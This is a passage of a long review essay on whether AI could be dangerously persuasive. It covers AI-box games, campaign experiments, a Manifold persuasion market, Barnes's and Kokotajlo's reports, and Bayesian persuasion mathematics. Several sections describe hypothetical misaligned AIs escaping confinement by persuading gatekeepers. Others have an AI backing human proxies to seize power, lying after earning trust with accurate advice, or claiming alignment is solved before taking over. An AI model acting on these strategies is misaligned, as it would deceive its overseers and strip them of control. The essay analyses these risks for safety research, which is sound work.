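The commenter who defended individual persuasion also pointed out that people's preferences are inconsistent. In the textbook case, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge them a small fee for each swap until they are back where they started with less money. Real people would probably notice after a round or two. More realistically, an AI could choose which of someone's conflicting commitments to bring up. An official who values both loyalty and results might keep an adviser after a conversation about one and dismiss the same adviser after a conversation about the other. This gives the AI leverage only where the person is already divided, so it helps less against a gatekeeper who sees no reason to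 open the box.

Gietelink Oldenziel also argues from history. He says famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and he knows of no good example of someone who did it repeatedly in different political environments. He concludes that most of them were the right person at the right time. Participants in the thread named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Lyndon Johnson, as portrayed in Robert Caro's biography, as people with obviously exceptional gifts. Luck could explain these careers, as it could Hitler's, so they are weak evidence of exceptional gifts. The lack of repeated success is also weak evidence, because hardly anyone gets the chance to rise to power in several countries.

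The same commenter argued that success in almost every field correlates with general intelligence, even among the most able people, so most fields must have high ceilings. Someone replying partly agreed, but said that the correlation is weaker in some fields than in others, and that where outcomes are hard to predict, extra intelligence still helps but with rapidly diminishing returns. This version of the sceptical view seems more defensible than a fixed ceiling.

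Even if persuasive skill has a ceiling, an AI's effects may be large. Gietelink Oldenziel says that once salespeople have some basic competence, their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. An AI could do both on an enormous scale, winning over many more people without becoming any better at convincing a particular person who refuses.

### Campaigns and advertising

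The best evidence that people resist professional persuaders comes from American elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 earlier field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine of their own. When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Their best guess was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate the earlier experiments allowed was one in 175.

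Kalla and Broockman ran their own experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It first recruited voters to online surveys on many subjects, so that they wouldn't connect the questions with the visit. Canvassers then visited them, discussing the candidates with some, with a focus on the issue the voter had just named as most important, and using a placebo script with the others. Follow-up surveys compared the two groups. Because the comparison included only people who had answered the door, the lack of effect can't be due to voters who never heard the message.

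Opposing campaigns also can't have cancelled out the effect, because they would have had to answer the message only for the voters who received it, without knowing who those voters were. Kalla and Broockman think the explanation is that, by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the main arguments from the news and remembered what they cared to, and most of them use the party label to decide how to vote.

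The exceptions fit this explanation. Contacting voters months before a general election shifted the vote by about 3 percentage points on average when the effect was measured immediately, leaving out one study with unusual results. In the two earlier studies that measured again later, the effect had faded. Campaigns also had effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and in votes on ballot measures. A question such as whether to release an AI has no party label, and most people haven't heard the arguments about it many times. In those respects it is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, so the estimate of zero for general elections is a poor guide to it.

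Better methods also seem to help. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman report that Working America used early experiments to find which voters responded to its canvassers. In the presidential race in one state, canvassing those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than canvassing voters chosen by polling, experience and intuition. Persuadable groups existed only in some elections, and finding them took large experiments that few campaigns could afford. An AI that held millions of conversations could run such experiments continuously. In HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*, Broockman said that campaigns needed much more creativity and willingness to try new things. He and Kalla had found large and lasting effects from doorstep conversations about LGBTQ rights.

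Barnes collects similar evidence. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. In a review she cites, propaganda and misinformation typically moved vote shares by 1 or 2 percentage points. But the people affected had often seen only a few minutes of it a week on television, and Barnes suspects that human persuaders are limited mainly by how little time they can spend with each person.

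Two commenters on her report disagreed about whether advertising shows otherwise. One argued that direct-response marketing, which asks people to buy something immediately, proves that certain arguments persuade people on a large scale, because marketers can show different versions of an ad to different people and see at once which brings in more money. The other replied that rigorous studies find only tiny effects from advertising and that weaker methods greatly overestimate them. The first commenter said those studies concerned brand advertising, which aims to make a company better known. The second pointed to a 2017 study by Johnson and colleagues that tracked purchases, sign-ups and searches for a shop's location across 2.2 billion Google ads and still found small effects. When asked repeatedly for studies showing large effects, the first commenter could only point to the industry's long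 history of testing.

The sceptic had the stronger argument. Comparing two versions of an ad shows which one sells more, but not how many of the buyers would have bought without an ad. Both commenters could still be right about their own evidence, because an ad that costs almost nothing to show can be profitable even if it persuades only one viewer in several thousand.

All this evidence comes from brief contact, mostly with strangers who use a prepared message. It counts strongly against the idea that the right few sentences will persuade almost anyone. We can learn much less from it about a conversation that lasts for hours, in which the persuader answers each objection as it comes up.

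### Counter-pressure and the Manifold market

The last argument is that persuasion provokes resistance from other people. It comes from an experiment in 2025 on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events. Yudkowsky had suggested testing for superhuman persuasion by opening a market whose owner would settle it as "no" unless an AI persuaded them to settle it as "yes". The writer of Manifold's newsletter set up a version with the site's users in place of the AI, to see what humans could do. He promised to try very hard to settle on "no", and allowed any method of persuasion except violence and other crimes.

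A couple of hundred people placed bets, which gave both sides a reason to try to influence him. Some threatened to leave bad ratings, and he announced that he wouldn't negotiate. Bribes in play money failed because he already had plenty. One user threatened to cut off his own toes. The most persistent, Tony, sent long messages every day that alternated between aggressive and friendly. He used an AI to help write them and to search for personal details to mention. Tony was pleasant when he later met the owner in person, and he turned out to have a side bet with his son on the result.

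On the last day, several users pledged donations to charity and Tony explained that the outcome would become part of his family's history. The owner fell asleep early and settled the market as "yes" the next morning. The donations came to about $4,000, and he thought people might have given half of that anyway. Earlier in the month he had said that $10,000 would certainly be enough. He later recalled that at the start he would have put his chance of giving in at about 20%.

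He mainly concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other. When the "yes" side worked harder, so did the "no" side, and each side could match whatever the other offered. He expected opponents to counter AI-written political messages just as easily.

The result doesn't support this very well, since the counter-pressure failed and he gave in. A critic in the comments pointed out that pressure often builds on itself. At a party, one person urges a friend to have a beer and soon the whole group is chanting "drink". Other attempts provoke no reaction, as when someone scrolls past an ad. The owner replied that the "no" side had been effective for a while and would have made no effort if the "yes" side hadn't. That is plausible for a public contest where both sides have something to gain, but a gatekeeper alone in a private chat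 with an AI has nobody arguing the other way.

The critic's more basic objection was that the experiment had shown only what it took to persuade one person. Someone else might have refused and concluded the opposite about persuasion in general. Another Manifold user opened an identical market and said he would be much harder to persuade. The original market's owner conceded that he could have set a higher bar, but he thought a month of varied attempts was more informative than a dozen narrow studies. He also suggested judging persuaders by how much they spend. If an AI could have got the same result from him with $30 of computing and a cute piece of string in the post, he would count that as moderate evidence of superhuman persuasion.

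The objection is right that the market price can't show how much pressure an average person would withstand. Much of what moved this person was also an offer of donations rather than an argument. Still, he is another example of someone who resolved to refuse, thought he probably would, and then gave in.

### What would refute a low ceiling

If human resistance sets a low limit, persuasiveness should level off as AI improves, with the best systems only a little more persuasive than the best humans. The sceptical view would therefore be consistent with an AI that narrowly beat human experts, or one that swung an election by slightly shifting the views of millions of people.

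This view would be refuted if AIs' success kept rising, well past that of the best humans, against people who had good reason to refuse. An experiment could recruit gatekeepers who would lose a sum they cared about if they gave in, tell them they were talking to an AI that might mislead them, and forbid bribes and threats. Expert humans and successive AI systems would get equal time. If the humans won 5 games in 100 and the AIs won 10, then 30, then 60, it would be very hard to believe that individuals' resistance sets a low limit.

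For elections, the test would be a randomised trial in the last weeks of a general election, with ordinary voters not selected for being persuadable. If a conversation with an AI changed 5 votes in 100 and the change lasted until polling day, the effect would be nearly nine times the most optimistic estimate from the earlier campaign experiments. Sceptics would need to say beforehand how far above the best humans they think the ceiling is, because otherwise they could raise it after each result.

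## The view that moderate persuasion and earned trust would be enough

A third group of writers thinks an influential AI would seldom face someone who resists it, the situation that believers in superhuman persuasion and sceptics both tend to imagine. It could change a society by being slightly more persuasive than today's advertisers and campaigners, or change an official's decisions by being the adviser the official already relies on. Neither requires the ability to talk a determined gatekeeper into letting it out of confinement, so a low ceiling on persuasive skill wouldn't rule out either.

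### Small improvements in persuasion tools

Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* is an early, cautious statement of this view. He doubted that AI propaganda would drive the world insane. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences against them also improved, leaving people somewhat worse at reasoning together. He thought even this would matter, because such a society would be slower to notice and solve its problems, including those that AI creates, and more prone to war and sectarian conflict.

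Several of the tools Kokotajlo describes already exist in weaker forms. "Analyzers" test messages on samples of people, as political campaigns do with focus groups. "Feeders" choose what people read, as search engines and news feeds do. Chatbots talk to people directly, and "coaches" tell a human persuader what to say next. None of these requires AGI, and all benefit from better language models and larger records of past conversations. He thinks selective reporting is a much bigger problem than fake news, and a feeder can do it without showing anyone a false sentence.

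Kokotajlo argues that small gains are enough to matter, giving the example of a tool that makes an idea spread at a 10% higher rate. If that advantage applies at each of ten rounds of sharing, the tenth round reaches about 2.6 times as many people as it otherwise would (1.1^10). The advantage lasts only while rival ideas lack the same help, but he expects unequal access because large movements have more money and data. He thinks the likely result is fewer and more powerful ideologies. A commenter suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave.

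He also expects movements to use these tools on their own members. This avoids much of the resistance that sceptics emphasize, because many people would like to strengthen the beliefs they already hold. A church member might happily use a chatbot that strengthens their faith, and a party activist might use one that answers every doubt about the party.

Kokotajlo thinks collective reasoning has become worse on balance over the last decade or so, despite search engines and Wikipedia, but he offers little evidence that better communication technology has harmed it. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, has the impression that most past alarms of this kind were mistaken, and says social media probably doesn't increase polarization. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that persuasion tools aren't special, because any change in technology or education affects which ideas spread, but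 still thought a sudden change called for unusual caution. Kokotajlo himself gave only a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment (getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend).

### Barnes's tests

Human persuaders have limited time, and Barnes expects AI to remove that limit. Friends and partners probably affect people's views far more than campaigns do, and an AI companion, tutor, therapist or assistant could spend as much time with someone as a friend does. It could therefore change people's views a lot even if it were no more persuasive per hour than a human.

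In Barnes's test for "highly competent persuasion", a person is warned that they are about to talk to an AI that can produce realistic fake videos and may be lying to them. They then talk to it for as long as they want. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person ends up trusting it more than other sources and would keep choosing it over those sources for the next few days. It doesn't have to change any particular opinion. Barnes points out that an AI doesn't need to persuade someone permanently in one conversation if the person trusts it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

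She has two tests for "moderately competent persuasion", each with the same 50% threshold:

- **Companion:** After some months, the person has an emotional bond with an AI designed for them. It affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever controls the AI can choose which opinions it conveys.
- **Assistant:** The AI gives correct and useful answers on everyday matters where the person knows the truth. The person therefore expects it to be more reliable than their friends on questions where they don't, and lets it filter much of the information they receive.

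An AI assistant can convince users by earning their trust. Users who find it right on questions they can check start to trust it on questions they can't. This is often sensible, since an assistant that is right about tax rules may well be right about a pension. But the reasoning fails if training has made the AI accurate only where users would catch its mistakes. Barnes worries that companies will train AIs on customers' reactions, which would reward the AIs for telling people what they want to hear. Such an AI could mislead its users even if nobody had set out to build a persuasive system.

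Barnes gave highly competent persuasion a 15% chance of becoming technically possible early enough to matter, and gave each moderate version 30%, though she called these "very made-up numbers". The estimates assumed about $100 million of effort beyond general progress in AI. By "early enough" she meant at least a year before AIs could make long-term strategic plans. Once they could, she thought, people should worry more about what the AIs were planning than about persuasion as a separate problem.

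She also calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations. This weakens the objection that an AI couldn't get enough feedback to learn persuasion. She acknowledges, though, that the changes people report right after a conversation may not last or affect what they do. Follow-up surveys would help, and companies whose users return every day could observe changes over months.

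One commenter thought that even her moderate tests required more persuasive ability than a dangerous AI would need. In the commenter's alternative scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any charming companions. An hour a week of partisan content might then move someone four percentile points along the political spectrum instead of two. The commenter made up these figures to illustrate how an AI could be dangerous without being remarkably persuasive.

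Barnes estimates that persuasion, apart from misalignment, poses perhaps a tenth of the risk of more standard alignment failures. This can understate how important she thinks persuasion is, because the two problems overlap. She adds that it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception. In a later note, she says her report focuses too much on whether dangerous persuasion will arrive before strategic AI. She suspects the bigger danger arises if developers solve alignment in a narrow sense while people remain too poor at philosophy to keep persuasive AI from distorting how they reflect on their values.

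### Taking power through other people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a more recent forum post, grew out of its writer's argument with a friend. The friend thought of power as an efficient market, meaning that competition has already used up the easy ways to get it. He added that a computer can be hacked suddenly, but societies adapt because people notice strange events and push back.

The writer answered that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of countries, so a superintelligence could choose ambitious people as its proxies and help them do the same. The writer expects an AI to have faster routes to power and offers this one as a minimum. This route requires no more persuasive ability than some humans have had.

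The obvious objection is luck, which sceptics of high skill ceilings also raise. The writer accepts that luck plays a part but thinks an AI could cope with it. Lenin failed for years before a war created his opportunity, and an AI could also wait. It could support many proxies at once and give more help to those who made progress. If a hundred proxies each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time.

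The friend's point about adaptation is a good reply to this calculation, because the chances probably wouldn't be independent. If journalists discovered that an AI was secretly directing one politician, they would start looking for others. The writer replies that societies have failed to adapt in time before, especially during crises, and that AI may itself cause one through unemployment. Dictators have also held power until they died. So adaptation makes secret, repeated attempts riskier, but they could still succeed.

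Commenters disagreed about what would happen if everyone had a persuasive AI. One expected more people to compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. Another thought a few owners of the most expensive systems might use them to dominate everyone else. The friend's argument is stronger in the first case, because his market for power depends on many capable competitors.

An AI might not need to persuade a national leader. The writer thinks it would first target the heads of AI companies, who already tend to expect AI to go well. These companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. A commenter asked what an AI would do with power if it still needed humans to run civilisation. Someone replied that it could convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the building of robots and then take over. They added that people would probably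 build robots just as quickly if alignment really had been solved, so the speed wouldn't reveal that anything was wrong.

The historical examples don't show how an AI would keep its influence over a dictator who owes his position to it. Once he has an army and a police force, he can stop listening. The AI would keep its influence only if he still wanted its advice, so this plan also depends on trust.

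### The adviser who is usually right

Cody Rushing, who wrote *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, thinks the usual picture of an AI as a salesman is misleading. People will trust it because trusting it has served them well. The politician misled about a longtime adviser is the post's main example, and the mechanism behind it has five steps:

1. Officials and their staff give the AI more of their work because it helps them.
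2. Its advice keeps turning out to be right, including when it is surprising.
3. It starts to summarize their documents, choose what they read and advise their colleagues, so other sources increasingly repeat what it has told them.
4. It makes a false claim that looks like its earlier surprising but true ones.
5. Nobody has a special reason to check the claim, and many of the obvious ways of checking lead back to the same AI.

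The first step is already under way. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. A commenter on the post gave an example of a failure to check an AI's claims. British police had banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, and the evidence they cited included an earlier visit to the UK that an AI had invented. According to the commenter, the local police chief resigned after the error came to light. The case shows that an institution can act on an AI's false claim even when it could have looked up the facts, and that outsiders can discover the error when the decision is public and the people it affects object.

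The good record in the second step can't rule out a later lie. Suppose the AI has been right about 99 of its last 100 surprising claims. An AI that told the truth whenever that built trust, and lied only when a lie could win something important, would have the same record. Random checks would help little against a single lie, because an official who verified one claim in twenty would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching it.

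Sacking a trusted colleague is a serious step, and most officials would look harder at a claim that called for it. Rushing allows for this by describing a politician who thinks hard about the decision, remains very uncertain, and then follows the AI because it has been the most capable adviser on other hard decisions. So the mechanism depends heavily on the third step, since a politician with independent sources could consult them while in doubt.

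Asking the AI to justify itself may make things worse. MIT Sloan describes research in which professionals questioned a language model's output. The model affirmed their comments, adopted their language and wrote "we", as if it were their partner. The researchers concluded that asking questions and pointing out inconsistencies are poor checks on a system that responds with persuasion. People use the same methods on human advisers, so an official may believe they have checked the AI properly.

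Rushing argues that a lie may survive protests from the people it harms, because the AI may filter out those protests or summarize them uncharitably. Even if an unfairly sacked employee gets into the politician's office, the politician hears one argument against a belief that many sources seem to support. Rushing also cites how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. This is weak evidence about sincere belief, because they had money at stake and may not have believed what they said, but it does show that a correction can be available for years without changing how powerful people behave.

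Someone who checks everything will work more slowly than a rival who doesn't, and Rushing expects those who trust capable AIs to outcompete those who don't. The blogger Dynomight came to a similar view after thinking about how much time and trust an AI would have. According to Rushing's summary, Dynomight previously hadn't considered that opting out would be painful, that everyone else would be using the AI, and that it could be completely honest and candid. If Dynomight is right about honesty, an AI could gain enormous influence without the lie in the fourth step.

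Rushing's argument is about the AIs in a role-playing exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. These AIs outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and make AI research a hundred times faster. Rushing thinks such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a loyal adviser.

### Persuasion or deference

A commenter who disagreed with the post compared these AIs to human technical advisers, who also have biases and often exaggerate threats from their own field. Politicians sometimes trust human advisers too much or too little, but democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems until events moved so fast that leaders could no longer understand their choices, even with help from advisers who disagreed with each other.

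Rushing answered that human advisers can't easily influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still mostly judge for themselves whether an adviser is right. An AI, by contrast, could advise everyone and control much of what they read. Rushing conceded that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive. The commenter agreed that people would probably be strongly tempted to defer to such an AI on every question of strategy, but found it "weird" to call the AI extremely persuasive when the argument didn't depend much on persuasion. The commenter thought the problem was how to build AI advisers that people can safely trust.

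Rushing's title is accurate in the broad sense of persuasion, but the commenter's wording is more useful for deciding what to measure. Tests in which strangers argue with a chatbot for ten minutes would be a poor measure of this danger, because the strangers have no history with the chatbot. An AI could do badly on those tests and still mislead an official who had relied on it for a year, while one that beat every human debater might have little influence over an official who had caught it lying.

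Whether we call this persuasion or deference also affects which evidence and remedies are relevant. Sceptics cite findings that campaigns barely move voters and that people resist sources they distrust, but these are weak evidence about deference because they concern speakers who haven't earned the listener's trust. Teaching people to spot bad arguments won't protect someone who isn't evaluating an argument. For that person, it matters more whether the AI is honest when a lie would benefit it.

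### Delusions after long chatbot use

Some people have developed delusions, or had existing ones worsen, while talking to chatbots over long periods. Forum writers call this "AI psychosis", a popular label rather than an established diagnosis. People often cite it to show how easily AI can influence someone, according to *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats these cases as clear evidence that existing AIs can "hack" people. Its writer says some of those affected wreck their lives for nothing except the belief that they are historically important or intellectually special.

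The post doesn't say how common this is, and that can't be estimated from the number of known cases. If a billion people use chatbots and only one in 100,000 develops a delusion connected with them, there will be 10,000 cases, enough for a constant supply of alarming stories. Some people who talk to a chatbot while becoming delusional would also have become delusional without it. A useful estimate would compare the rate of new delusions among heavy users with the rate among similar people who seldom use chatbots.

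Even a higher rate among heavy users might not show that the chatbots were responsible, because the illness may be causing the heavy use. Someone at the start of a manic or psychotic episode may stay awake all night talking to a chatbot. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but supposes that smarter models will affect more people who aren't. That is possible, but we can't tell from cases among vulnerable people whether, or how quickly, the risk would spread to others.

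Forum readers may also see more of these cases than most people do. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon wished that LessWrong had a standard post for talking such users out of their delusions and pointed to examples among the site's rejected submissions. In the same thread, someone spent 20 minutes asking chatbots where to publish this kind of material, and they all suggested LessWrong.

Causing a delusion is also different from convincing someone of a chosen conclusion. A chatbot that agrees with whatever a user says can strengthen the user's own strange idea without steering them towards a particular belief. Barnes notes that people with brain damage sometimes believe extraordinary things, for example that impostors have replaced their family, but inducing a specific belief seems much harder. She adds that beliefs about whom to trust might be easier to manipulate, which could be part of how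 cults work. If she is right, these cases are better evidence about trust than about argument.

An AI seeking power would also need the right people to become attached to it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined a likeable AI getting a few talented engineers and security experts to work together on its behalf. But the people this commenter had seen fall in love with chatbots were mostly older, and few had those skills. The commenter didn't know whether technical people were harder to charm or just disliked the way current chatbots write.

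### What would show that trust matters more than argument

An experiment could separate the effects of persuasive argument and earned trust by varying them independently. Half the participants would use an assistant at work for six months and find it almost always right, while the other half would first use it on the day of the test. The assistant would then make the same false recommendation to everyone, giving some people in each group a strong argument for it and others no argument. Participants could discover the error with 20 minutes' work and would lose money if they followed the recommendation.

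Suppose 60% of the experienced users accepted the bare assertion and 65% accepted the argued version, compared with 10% and 20% of the newcomers. Six months of good advice would then have raised acceptance by 45 to 50 percentage points, while a strong argument would have raised it by only 5 to 10. If the argument had the larger effect instead, that would suggest the assistant's reasoning mattered more than its record.

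The experiment should also record who checked, and repeat the test with larger losses. Under Rushing's mechanism, experienced users would check less even when the stakes are high. If they instead checked carefully in those cases, an AI could still mislead them about many small things, but a good track record would be much less useful for getting them to accept an important lie.

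## What arguments would convince a careful listener, and what being convinced would show

Unlike an official who follows an assistant because of its record, a careful listener judges the AI's arguments. They may still be unable to find a flaw in an argument from a far more capable AI. Whether they should then believe its conclusion depends on how the AI chose what to say and how often it could have produced an equally good argument for something false.

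### Arguments and the minds they work on

No argument would convince every possible mind. Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) reaches this conclusion partly by counting. About two to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, and the claim that all of them would accept the same argument is false if even one would not.

Yudkowsky also gives a physical version. Suppose a mind contains a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to -3 volts. No argument, however good, can stop him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

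How a mind responds to evidence depends on the assumptions it starts with. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one to the count of each colour, giving a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. Another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7, because it started with different assumptions about the barrel, called priors. Some philosophers would like to remove all such assumptions and find an argument that convinces whatever remains. Yudkowsky argues that this would leave something like a rock, which no argument could convince.

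Yudkowsky was arguing against the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the true morality and obey it. His point also applies to an AI that argues with people, since intelligence alone can't guarantee that a suitable argument exists. But people resemble each other far more than they resemble a random possible mind, and he concedes that some series of arguments might compel any human with an intact brain, jokingly giving the example of whatever he says to win AI-box games.

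Some readers think it is trivial that no argument is universally compelling. They say that people who call mathematical proofs universally compelling mean that anyone who accepts the axioms and reasons properly ought to accept the theorem, not that a proof would convince a madman or a pocket calculator. "Compelling" can therefore describe an argument that does change people's minds or one that should. A superintelligence might find arguments that would change almost anyone's mind even though they shouldn't.

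To convince a careful listener, an AI has to start from something the listener already accepts or can check, and proceed by steps the listener recognises as sound. It can supply missing factual premises by pointing to observations, but on questions of value it can only appeal to what the listener already cares about. This may not restrict the AI much, because people care about so many conflicting things.

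### The clever arguer

Even if every premise is true, the listener has to consider why they are hearing these premises and not others. Yudkowsky imagines that the owner of a sealed box hires a clever arguer to persuade a buyer that it contains a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave some out. For example, the arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on boxes without them. If the buyer adds up such signs without considering what was left out, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can convince them whether or not the box contains a diamond.

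*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), another of Yudkowsky's posts, uses the example of a coin to explain how to avoid this. The coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads, landing heads two times in three, or towards tails, landing heads one time in three. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

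The probability that the coin favours heads depends heavily on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, and would have reported tails too, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so three heads raise them from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If the speaker always reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is only 6%. A speaker who wants the listener to believe that the coin favours heads might report three heads whenever there are at least three to report. A coin that favours heads produces at least three 99.7% of the time, but a coin that favours tails also does so 70% of the time, so the report raises the probability only from 50% to 59%.

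Yudkowsky draws the same lesson from the Monty Hall problem. In this game-show puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no money behind it. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant hasn't picked, the contestant doubles their chance of winning by switching to the remaining door. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses. The contestant sees nothing behind the opened door in both cases, so they need to consider the rule the host followed in choosing to show it to them.

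It is hard for a listener to work out why a much cleverer speaker said something. In a forum discussion of filtered evidence, one participant suggested that knowing exactly why someone said something could, in the worst case, require knowing everything they would say later. A listener who could predict a superintelligence that well would have little need for its advice.

Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who dislikes an argument usually knows the subject and has already heard the best points on their own side, so a new fact on the other side should still shift their view. Filtering is most dangerous when a person is new to a question and hears only one side. Courts try to solve this problem by giving each side its own clever arguer, which is also the idea behind AI debate.

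A weak argument from a selective speaker can also count against the speaker's conclusion. If a prosecutor's only evidence that Bob is a murderer is a fight he had in middle school, the jury should become less suspicious of Bob, because a prosecutor with witnesses would have called them. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* describes a statistical model of this effect. If the listener knows that a speaker leaves out weak points, a point weaker than they expected can reasonably move them away from the speaker's conclusion. So if a superintelligence offers only a decent argument for its own safety, its makers have a reason to worry.

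### How far a known persuader can get

Economists have worked out how much a persuader can gain from a listener who understands exactly what the persuader is doing. In the main example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

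With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for some fraction *x* of innocent ones. After a "guilty" result, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The judge will convict if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*x* to be at most 0.3. The largest fraction that works is *x* = 3/7. The investigation then returns "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent.

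Half of the people convicted are innocent. The judge makes the right decision 70% of the time, as often as if they had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. Nobody has lied to the judge or hidden a result, and the judge has reasoned correctly, but only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation.

The prosecutor still faces a limit. If the judge reasons correctly, their belief beforehand must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise they could predict which way the evidence would move them, and should have moved already. In the example, the judge ends up at 50% with probability 0.6 and at zero with probability 0.4, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit correct reasoning places on the persuader.

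If a listener starts with probability *p* for some claim, the probability *q* that they end up at or above some higher level *t* is at most *p*/*t*. Those outcomes contribute at least *q* × *t* to the listener's average final probability, and the other outcomes can't contribute less than zero. Since the average must equal *p*, *q* × *t* can't exceed *p*. For the judge, the bound is 0.3/0.5 = 60%, so the prosecutor has done as well as anyone could.

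Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a 1% chance that a confined AI is safe, and will release it only on reaching 90%. If the gatekeeper knows how the AI chooses what to say, they should expect at most a 0.01/0.9 chance, or about 1.1%, of reaching 90%. Most of that is the chance that the AI is safe and persuades them. If the AI is unsafe, its chance of getting the gatekeeper to 90% is at most about 0.11%, or one in 900.

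Talking for longer doesn't help the AI. If every conversation ended as soon as the gatekeeper reached 90%, the average belief at the end would still be 1%, so the same bound limits the chance that the gatekeeper ever reaches 90%, however long or cleverly the AI argues. The gatekeeper's threshold matters much more. If the gatekeeper would release the AI at 10%, the bound rises from 1.1% to 10%.

If people reasoned like this, it would be false that a superintelligence could convince almost anyone of almost anything. But real listeners don't meet these conditions, and neither do the AIs that would talk to them.

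### Ways past the bound

The listener may be wrong about how the speaker chooses what to report. In the coin example, a listener who believes the speaker picked three flips in advance will become 89% confident that the coin favours heads after hearing that all three were heads. If the speaker is instead choosing heads to report, this will happen 70% of the time even when the coin favours tails. For a listener who understood how the speaker was choosing, the bound would limit that mistake to at most 12.5% of the time. A persuader therefore gains a lot by seeming impartial, even if everything it says is true.

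The model also assumes that the persuader can't hide or distort a result after seeing it. An AI in a text chat has no such restriction unless someone imposes one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies what happens when the listener can't be sure whether a result has been distorted. In one example, a central bank publishes a report that is sometimes official and sometimes whatever the country's leader wanted, and the firm that reads it can't tell which.

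In the prosecutor example, the original scheme fails if there is a 20% chance that the prosecutor writes "guilty" whatever the investigation found, because more than half of the defendants reported guilty are then innocent. The prosecutor can restore the 60% conviction rate with a stricter investigation that wrongly accuses only 2/7 of innocent defendants. But if the chance of such forgery exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, no investigation will persuade the judge to convict.

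The corresponding limit for the gatekeeper is far stricter. To go from 1% to 90%, the gatekeeper would have to believe that an unsafe AI had less than about a one in 900 chance of making the same case. They could hardly believe this if the case contained only the AI's own assertions, since an unsafe AI would have every reason to make them too. A careful gatekeeper would need to see something that an unsafe AI could hardly produce, such as a proof about the AI's design that an independent program can check. They would also need good reason to think that the proof describes the real machine.

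The most important gap in the theory is that it deals with evidence but not arguments. The mathematics assumes that listeners have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody has done. A mathematician might give a conjecture a 1% chance of being true, then read a short proof and become almost certain within an hour, without observing anything new about the world or accepting any new axioms. The bound gives no protection here, because the proof wouldn't change an ideal reasoner's beliefs and only brings the mathematician's beliefs closer to them.

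A superintelligence would be very good at showing people what follows from their beliefs, but it might also be very good at convincing them that something follows when it doesn't. A proof with a well-hidden mistake could convince a mathematician as well as a valid one could, and an argument in politics or ethics has many more places to hide a mistake.

Even when the bound holds, it limits only what the listener should expect. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people start with different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view. An AI that knows it is safe and can prove it will expect to convince the gatekeeper every time. The gatekeeper, who thinks only one AI in a hundred is safe, expects to be convinced about once in a hundred times.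 If most of the AIs they meet are in fact safe and can prove it, the gatekeeper will keep being convinced and will be right each time.

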